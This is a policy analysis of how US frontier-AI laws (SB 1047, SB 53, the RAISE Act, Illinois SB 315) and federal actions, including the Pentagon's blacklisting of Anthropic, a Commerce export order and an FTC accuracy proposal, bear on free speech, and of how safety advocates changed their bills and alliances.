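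Colorado's first Act, an anti-discrimination law, gave developers a reason to change how their systems judged people. SB 53, a frontier safety law, lets a developer train a model to express any opinion about race, fairness or politics, as long as the company publishes its safety plan and follows it. A ruling that training is expressive would threaten SB 53 much less than it would threaten a law like SB 1047, which would have banned the release of some models, or a future law dictating which requests a model must refuse.

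xAI's earlier lawsuit against California is closer to the dispute over SB 53. It argued that a training-data transparency law compelled speech, according to HODL FM's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado* (2026). A federal court applied First Amendment scrutiny to xAI's claims in March 2026. That establishes only that a developer can raise the objection, since a law can survive scrutiny. Neither of xAI's suits concerns SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315.

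### Anthropic's case against the Pentagon

Anthropic won a First Amendment case in August 2026 on grounds that had little to do with whether a model's output is speech. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and publicly explained why. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

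The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) held that blacklisting Anthropic was unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism of the government. Officials said they could no longer trust Anthropic, but the court found that they wanted to make a public example of it. A few days before calling Anthropic a security threat, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated it as essential to national security. The court stressed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. The government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), and Anthropic was still fighting a second designation in another court.

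The case brought together organisations that had taken different positions on the state bills. In June, FIRE, EFF, the libertarian Cato Institute, Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, had opposed SB 1047 and SB 53, while Anthropic had cautiously supported the first and endorsed the second. The association's willingness to defend a recent opponent suggests some commitment to free speech, but it also had a practical reason, since any AI company might fear the same treatment.

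*Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026) makes two arguments. One, about retaliation, is strong and similar to the court's reasoning. The other is that Claude's safeguards express Anthropic's values, so the Pentagon was compelling speech when it demanded that Anthropic drop them. The signatories quote FIRE's president, Greg Lukianoff, describing Claude as "a system that talks, explains, summarizes, argues, and refuses".

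That description is accurate but fits the dispute badly. The court found that the limits on military use existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Dropping them would have changed what the Pentagon was allowed to do with Claude, but not necessarily what Claude wrote. The brief's main example is a version of Claude that selects targets and launches missiles without human involvement. Launching missiles is not expression, though Anthropic had good reasons to refuse this use.

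The argument about safeguards could also be used against safety laws. If a model's safeguards are its developer's speech, then a state compels speech when it requires a particular safeguard, just as the Pentagon does when it forbids one. The brief quotes a law-review article suggesting that requiring companies to train particular principles into their models could be compelled speech. SB 53 largely avoids this problem because it lets developers choose their own safeguards. Legislators who wanted to specify what a model must refuse would have to answer this argument, which was made on behalf of the AI company best known for supporting safety laws.

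### The June export order

In June the federal government came much closer to licensing than SB 53 or the RAISE Act did. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system in which developers could let officials examine powerful models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power against Anthropic alone.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before transferring two models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (The Next Web, 2026). On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos for selected government organisations, and four days later it lifted the controls (dates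 from *Fable's Return and Fallout*).

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export law. It was also a reversal, since the same department had announced in May 2025, as Just Security points out, that it would scrap the Biden administration's AI export rule because the rule would have stifled innovation.

The order's legal basis was doubtful even apart from the First Amendment. Under export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But the rules require a "release" of the technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that using a chatbot may not be a release, because the user receives answers but never sees the weights or source code.

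The government could reply that a foreign company can collect many answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. According to the review, the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code an export, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make sharing answers one either. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied its restrictions to foreigners of every nationality.

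Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, brought a speech-related claim on 23 June, before Anthropic's models returned. It argued, among other things, that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which a law on economic sanctions bars the government from restricting. But Commerce had acted under a different law, which lacks that limit. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which may have left the court with little to decide.

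Legion's claim at least puts the user first, which is probably the best way to argue this kind of case. The order resembled the encryption rules in *Bernstein*, since an official demanded a licence without publishing a standard for granting one. But Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish source code for others to study, while Anthropic sells access to models and keeps the weights secret. Americans who lost a source of lawful information had a more natural complaint than the company that could no longer sell it.

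#### How EFF and others responded

On 18 June, Tori Noble and Corynne McSherry of EFF made the connection with *Bernstein* in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*. Under the heading "Decades Later, Code Is Still Speech", they wrote that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns as restricting encryption did. They thought export controls were especially easy to abuse when one official could impose them without clear standards. They suspected the order was another attempt to punish Anthropic, but said the public would lose even if it was only a misguided security measure.

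The article is less careful in places. It attributes the controls to an executive order, but they came in a letter from the Commerce Department. It also argues that Mythos was not uniquely dangerous because other models had similar abilities. That is a good reason to think the government was wrong to single out one company, but it doesn't show that the danger was small, since several models that can find and exploit software flaws are more worrying than one. EFF did accept that the real cybersecurity risks "may ultimately justify limited regulations".

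EFF had not made this argument against SB 1047 in its March 2024 letter. The most likely reason is that SB 1047 was still a bill, which EFF hoped to amend, while the Commerce order was already in force and had cut off every user. EFF first used the code-as-speech argument in 1995 against the Clinton administration and was now using it against the Trump administration, so its view does not seem to depend on which party is in power.

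EFF was more relaxed about the voluntary review system, which it called a "light-touch framework". HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks because the government could respond to a refusal by imposing export controls immediately. A free-speech group could have objected to that pressure as well. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors notices naming titles it thought unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book, but its notices mentioned possible prosecution, and distributors withdrew the titles. A developer who hands over a model because of what happened to Anthropic is in a similar position to those distributors. EFF relied on *Bantam Books* six weeks later, in a different dispute.

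FIRE's position is less clear, because a search found no FIRE statement on the export order. It had joined the brief for Anthropic in the Pentagon case the day before EFF published its article, so it was willing to oppose the administration on behalf of an AI company. But the brief concerned punishment for criticism and the design of Claude. It does not establish what FIRE thinks of licensing a model on security grounds, which is the federal question most similar to the one SB 1047 raised.

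### The FTC's proposal on accuracy

The December 2025 executive order told the Federal Trade Commission to issue a policy statement on state AI laws, and FTC (2026) published a draft on 1 July. The FTC bases its argument on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. It reasons that customers expect a chatbot to aim for accuracy, so a company may deceive them if it secretly steers the answers towards an ideological goal. A state law that required such steering would conflict with the federal ban, which would override it.

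The FTC's example was Colorado's first AI Act, which Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes as "since-revised". A company could avoid liability by prominently disclosing its ideological objectives to users.

Several organisations that dislike state AI laws objected. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) wrote in *Comments of TechFreedom* that the FTC may police only commercial speech, such as advertising, and that most chatbot answers are not commercial, though one that secretly promoted a paying advertiser would be. They pointed out that encyclopaedias have promised accuracy and impartiality for a century without the FTC checking their articles. In 2004 the agency's chairman declined to investigate the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced" because he could not judge the slogan without judging the news. Jung had argued a month before the comments that Congress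 should preempt state laws.

R Street still wanted Congress to create a national framework. But Purnell and Thierer (2026) argued in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* that the FTC was repeating Colorado's mistake. To enforce its policy, the agency would have to decide whether a company's stated ideology matched its code and its model's answers. They expected future administrations to use that power against their own opponents.

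The Cato Institute agreed with the FTC that some state AI laws threaten free speech, but warned against replacing many regulators with one that had the same power. It cited the filters Anthropic added when it brought Fable back, which pass questions on some dangerous subjects to a less capable model. Cato thought the FTC's theory might treat this as deception, because a user who expected the best available answer would get a worse one. Anthropic could probably protect itself by disclosing the filters clearly, but a policy aimed at political bias could still make companies more cautious about adding safeguards.

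Cato's comment also shows the confusion in the argument about Colorado. Cato blames SB 26-189 for the delays and the xAI lawsuit, but both concerned the earlier Act.

The International Center for Law & Economics, whose staff had joined the June 2024 letter against SB 1047, questioned the preemption theory itself. It knew of no state AI law that was impossible to obey without violating the FTC Act.

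These objections are fairly good evidence that the free-market groups believe their own free-speech arguments. The groups wanted a federal reason to set aside state AI laws, but they rejected the proposal's way of providing one. The evidence would be stronger if the proposal had not also exposed AI companies to federal lawsuits over their models' answers, which gave even a group concerned only with the industry's interests a reason to oppose it.

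NetChoice had praised the December order for its focus on the First Amendment seven months before the FTC published its draft, so the praise is not evidence that NetChoice supported this use of the order. The Future of Free Speech (2026), a free-expression group with no obvious stake in preemption, made much the same objection as TechFreedom, that the government would become the arbiter of truth.

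In their joint *Comments* (2026), Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation call the proposal a prior restraint, citing *Bantam Books*. This stretches the term, because no company would need the FTC's permission to release a model and the statement would not be legally binding. Their better argument is that the proposal discriminates by viewpoint. The draft gives "equity" and the correction of "historical injustices" as examples of distortion, which puts the government on one side of a political dispute. The groups add that a later commission could use the same power on climate science or vaccines, and that they would oppose that too.

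They also thought it would be unconstitutional to make a company announce that it puts ideology above accuracy, because this would force the company to profess a belief. They considered it much easier to defend a requirement to publish facts, such as the sources of its training data or a system prompt it has already written. They thought some audit and evaluation requirements would probably survive a court challenge too, but that current benchmarks were too unreliable to make compulsory.

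On that reasoning, much of SB 53 looks defensible, because a safety plan that a company already follows resembles an existing system prompt. EFF's position therefore differs from NetChoice's objection to the RAISE Act, though both groups invoke the rule against compelled speech.

The joint comment from EFF and its allies openly borrows arguments from the other camp. It cites Barthold's TechFreedom paper for the point that calling a chatbot a product does not stop its answers being speech. More unexpectedly, it takes an argument for regulating AI companies from a venture-capital firm. It cites a 2025 article by Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, to support compulsory "model cards", which are short documents that describe a model much as a nutrition label describes food.

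## How safety advocates changed their bills and alliances

Safety advocates moved from restricting releases to requiring disclosure. The drafting history gives more support to company opposition and the preferences of two governors as reasons for this change than to a wish to avoid the charge of prior restraint.

### The bills duty by duty

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to more closely match California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that she later signed those amendments. The table uses the amended RAISE Act, the version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed, and the enacted versions of SB 53 and SB 315.

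| Duty | Main objection | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | Prior restraint, open source | Yes | No | No | No |
| Be able to shut models down | Open source | Yes | No | No | No |
| Identify customers of large computing clusters | Privacy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hire an independent auditor | Compelled speech, if the findings are public | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
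| Publish a safety plan | Compelled speech | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report incidents | Compelled speech | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Protect whistleblowers | None of these | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees who handle risk | No | Employees who handle risk |
| File a statement before operating | Prior restraint | No | No | Yes | Yes |

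The ban on risky releases lasted longer than the table suggests. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI safeguards, pointed out in November 2025 that the RAISE Act still contained one. The version that New York's legislature passed in June would have barred developers from releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risks. The sponsors kept this provision for about a year after Chamber of Progress attacked SB 1047 as a prior restraint, and dropped it only in the agreement with Hochul.

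New York's sponsors learned from SB 1047 to leave out the shutdown requirement, which open-source developers had particularly disliked. National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025) describes the bill as partly shaped by SB 1047's failure and notes that it did not require a "kill switch".

SB 53 also left out the customer checks in SB 1047 that EFF had criticised. Dropping them may have helped win Oakland Privacy's full support for SB 53, though the group's reasons are not on record. The checks would have applied to cloud companies, so they also had no obvious place in a law about what developers disclose.

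All four bills require a published safety plan, but its purpose changed. Under SB 1047, the plan had to show how a developer would meet a legal duty to take reasonable care. The later laws contain no such duty, so a developer mostly has to keep its own promises. New York's law requires slightly more than California's because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle ten subjects, while California's requires them to describe how they approach those subjects.

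Illinois and New York went back to SB 1047's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but not to its definition of an incident. SB 1047 would have required a report if a theft of model weights demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Under all three later laws, a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. That makes the reports more factual and the requirement easier to defend against a compelled-speech challenge, but officials may hear about a theft too late to prevent the harm.

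Whistleblower protection raises none of the free-speech objections, since it helps people speak. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations still opposed SB 53's version, arguing that existing law already protected employees. SB 1047 would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk, while SB 53 and SB 315 cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing it. The final RAISE Act omits the whistleblower section that earlier drafts included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

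New York and Illinois also added a duty that SB 1047 lacked. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a nearly identical rule.

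The filing requirement resembles a licence, but neither law expressly allows officials to refuse a complete filing, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. It is closer to registering a business than to asking permission to publish. Still, a legislator worried about prior restraint would probably not have made it unlawful to operate a model without first filing papers with the state.

### Why the designs changed

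SB 53's sponsors presented its disclosure duties as a way to hold large developers to the same standard, not as a way to protect free speech. When Wiener announced the duties in July 2025, Encode AI (2025), a co-sponsor, said they would turn large developers' voluntary commitments into law and "level the playing field". The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) give a similar reason, that not all developers were publishing consistent and sufficient information. Neither document mentions the First Amendment. Anthropic's letter of support contrasted SB 53 with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates", but it objected to those mandates because they were inflexible.

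Lawyers may have raised free speech in private. But the Ninth Circuit had recently ruled against two California laws that made internet companies report on their policies or risks, so sponsors whose main worry was a free-speech lawsuit might have hesitated to build a bill around required reports.

The final RAISE Act shows clearer signs of caution about interstate commerce. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, a limit that MultiState thinks may help it withstand legal challenges. In 2024, a16z had complained that SB 1047 had no comparable limit.

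#### Newsom and the expert report

Newsom's influence on SB 53 is easier to see, because Wiener based its disclosure duties on the advice of the expert group that Newsom had set up after his veto. When Newsom signed the bill, the California Governor's Office said in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that it would boost innovation and protect the public. Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

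Yet SB 53 does not resolve the first objection in Newsom's veto message, that smaller models might be just as dangerous. It keeps SB 1047's computing threshold and places its main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The California Chamber of Commerce raised the same objection to SB 53, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a smaller developer with a powerful model. Newsom signed the bill anyway, which suggests he cared more about how much a law demanded of developers than about which models it covered.

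In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, an expert group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, an approach it summed up as "trust but verify" (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The group did not argue for or against any bill. It also said that legislators could act on simulations, tests and historical comparisons as well as on harm that had already happened. This answered critics of SB 1047, such as Representative Lofgren, who had objected to the bill's focus on hypothetical catastrophes.

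The group's eight principles do not mention free speech. Lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the reason, since one of the draft's reviewers was Peter Salib, the law professor who had argued in 2024 that AI outputs are not protected speech.

Legislators copied several of the principles into SB 53's findings, sometimes almost word for word. Bommasani and colleagues had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information-sharing as key instruments for increasing transparency, but SB 53's version of the sentence leaves out third-party evaluations. By then the bill no longer required independent audits, so the omission kept the findings from endorsing something the law did not require.

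The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved SB 53 by 10 votes to 0 after Wiener agreed to add audits. The audits were later removed, and committee staff listed the removal among changes meant to satisfy opponents. Staff also wrote that the audits had matched the expert group's emphasis on independent evaluation, so expert advice cannot explain their removal.

The experts had also called thresholds based on a company's general characteristics, such as revenue, "generally undesirable", because small companies can build risky models. Legislators nevertheless raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They followed the experts' advice on transparency, which many large developers already practised, but departed from it on two points where it would have made the law stricter.

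#### Pressure in New York

In New York, the companies' influence is harder to separate from the governor's. Tech:NYC, a trade group representing Google and Meta, urged Governor Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, and Alex Bores said that a16z had been calling legislators to rally opposition. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the final changes to a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards.

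Hochul also had a respectable policy reason to copy California. Bommasani and colleagues had urged states to make their laws more alike to lower developers' compliance costs. But that reason does not explain all of the cuts, because the final RAISE Act lacks the whistleblower protections in SB 53.

### Audits return in Illinois

Illinois legislators were already considering yearly audits before California dropped them, so SB 315 continued an existing effort. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues mentioned an Illinois bill that included audits. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls its audit requirement a significant step beyond the other states' laws.

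The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier-model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer pays the auditor but may not tie the fee to the result. It must give the auditor unredacted versions of its published documents, though it can require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its disclosure duties and safety plan, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

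Illinois restored a way to check developers' promises without bringing back the certificate that the June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have required before release, because the auditor does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A developer could still raise a compelled-speech objection, since it must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, including any criticism it disputes. But listed companies publish auditors' opinions on their accounts, and few people consider that forced speech.

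Senator Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315, said the law put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). She also called it bipartisan. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) sets out the law's duties without criticising or endorsing them.

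Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer comply by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if that law also requires independent audits. New York's similar provision covers only incident reporting. Congress could still override either state's law, but a federal version of SB 53 would not qualify as equivalent under SB 315 because SB 53 does not require independent audits.

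### New allies

SB 53 attracted many supporters from outside AI safety. The committee's list includes the California Federation of Labor Unions, the service workers' union SEIU California, the University of California, Anthropic, and the children's media group Common Sense Media. Several parents' groups also registered support.

On 24 September 2025, Encode and the youth group Design It For Us sent Newsom a letter with 21 other organisations, most of them concerned with children, young people or consumers (Encode AI, 2025). They argued that legislators had failed to act early on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. They thought legal protection might have let whistleblowers such as Frances Haugen, who exposed Facebook's internal research, come forward years earlier.

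The comparison is persuasive about what companies know that the public does not, but less so about the harms. SB 53 concerns events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage, and a chatbot that harms one teenager would fall far below that threshold. Since the bill gave child-safety groups little direct protection, they may have seen it as a precedent.

Their letter was also partly out of date, as some of the opponents' letters had been. It cited a provision no longer in the bill, on how developers justify safety decisions, and in one place named the Attorney General as the recipient of incident reports.

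The federal moratorium gave the same groups a stronger reason to work together, because it would have blocked child-protection laws aimed at AI as well as frontier safety laws. Encode AI says it led five open letters against the moratorium in six weeks, together representing more than 150 organisations and 850 parents. It calls its role "instrumental", which may be fair, although the moratorium also failed because Senator Blackburn abandoned her compromise.

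EFF and Mozilla, which had both criticized SB 1047, also opposed preemption, so they and safety advocates now wanted the same result. They did not have to agree on what a good state law would contain to oppose preemption. EFF could defend California's right to pass an AI law without registering support for SB 53, and it is not on the committee's list of supporters.

#### Utah's Republican bill

In 2026, a Republican-sponsored bill in Utah tested whether transparency rules for frontier AI could also appeal to conservatives. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, defended it in *The next fight over freedom will run through AI models* (The Blaze, 2026). According to Kendal, the bill would have required frontier companies to disclose serious risks, plan for safety, report major problems and protect whistleblowers. These are also the main duties under SB 53.

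The White House reportedly opposed the bill. David Sacks, its AI adviser, had said the administration wanted to stop Democratic states from putting "woke ideology" into AI models. Kendal replied that a transparency rule doesn't do that, and that Republican states should be allies in the effort. He also thought that European regulators and large companies would set the rules if America didn't.

Kendal uses free speech to argue for regulation. He worries that AI companies will shape what people read and think, as he believes social-media companies did, and he wants the public to know more about these companies. FIRE worries mainly about governments doing the shaping. A disclosure law can satisfy Kendal without dictating a model's output, but legislators might do harm if they tried to enforce his wider hope that constitutional principles will "shape" AI systems.

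Despite conservative interest, Utah did not pass a frontier transparency law before Illinois did. Levi and colleagues count Illinois as the third state with such duties, after California and New York. The White House's opposition also meant that Republican legislators who supported frontier transparency had to disagree with a Republican president, which may have made the alliance politically riskier for them than for Democrats.

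#### Where the alliances stop

Age checks on chatbots would probably divide these allies. To keep children off a chatbot, a company has to find out which users are adults, and it may ask everyone for identification or a face scan. A child-safety group may find that acceptable. FIRE objects to identity checks because they end anonymous access to lawful speech. EFF objected to SB 1047's customer records out of a related worry about companies collecting identifying information for the state. SB 53 avoids the dispute because it imposes duties only on developers.

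Some legislators want to combine frontier safety and child protection in one bill. In Illinois, Representative Daniel Didech introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which would require frontier developers and large chatbot companies to publish a plan for public safety and child protection. It would also require audits of large frontier developers. Its synopsis does not mention age checks, but legislators could easily add them to a bill of this kind. A combined bill would bring in parents' groups but risk losing civil-liberties groups that might have accepted the frontier provisions. SB 315, the bill that became law, covered only frontier models.

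Discrimination law could also divide conservatives from EFF. EFF defended Colorado's first AI Act, while the Trump administration attacked it as ideological. Kendal does not discuss discrimination laws, but he shares the administration's general worry about Democratic states using AI rules to promote "woke" ideology. Conservatives with that worry could support a law like Utah's and still oppose EFF over a bill on how AI systems treat different groups of people.

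Anthropic and the advocacy groups also agreed more about SB 53 than about what should follow it. In its letter of support, Anthropic wrote that frontier safety was ideally a federal matter and that it backed a state law because the federal government was moving too slowly. That position left room for a company to support SB 53 and later ask Congress for a similar national law.

### Is disclosure enough?

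Americans for Responsible Innovation called SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. It objected to four gaps:

- Verification. The state has no regular way to check whether developers keep their commitments, so it must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.
- Standards. A developer could publish a plan saying that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant.
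- Updating. California can amend its law fairly easily, but Congress might take years to revise a federal one.
- Emergencies. Officials have no special power to act if they learn that a catastrophe is about to happen.

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published plan, so a promise in the plan to add safeguards is binding. The group therefore slightly overstated its case when it said the bill never requires a developer to reduce a risk it has found. But the developer can weaken the plan for the future if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The committee's staff read the bill much as the group did, writing that developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

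Later state laws have filled some of these gaps. Illinois added verification, and New York let its new office write rules, including extra reporting requirements, which makes its law easier to update. But none of the three laws sets a minimum standard for safety plans or lets officials withdraw a dangerous model.

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that a modest bill could pass. SB 1047 would have done more but never took effect, while SB 53 gave other states a text to copy. SB 315 repeats many of SB 53's definitions almost word for word and adds audits. But Illinois shows that a governor would sign a stronger law, so California's advocates may have conceded more than they had to. The California Senate's 37–0 vote doesn't show whether they did, because senators voted before Wiener added the disclosure duties.

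xAI's challenge to AB 2013, the California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, gives some support to the claim that a disclosure law will survive in court. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

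SB 53 may be harder to defend as a rule about commercial speech, because a summary of catastrophic risks is less like ordinary product information than a description of training data is. However, the state has a stronger reason for requiring the summary.

The additions that Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted would carry different legal risks. Audits and minimum standards for cybersecurity or testing would mostly regulate what a company does. An emergency power to withdraw a model would come much closer to prior restraint, especially if officials could use it without going to court. Legislators could reduce that risk by requiring evidence of an imminent danger and a quick hearing before a judge.
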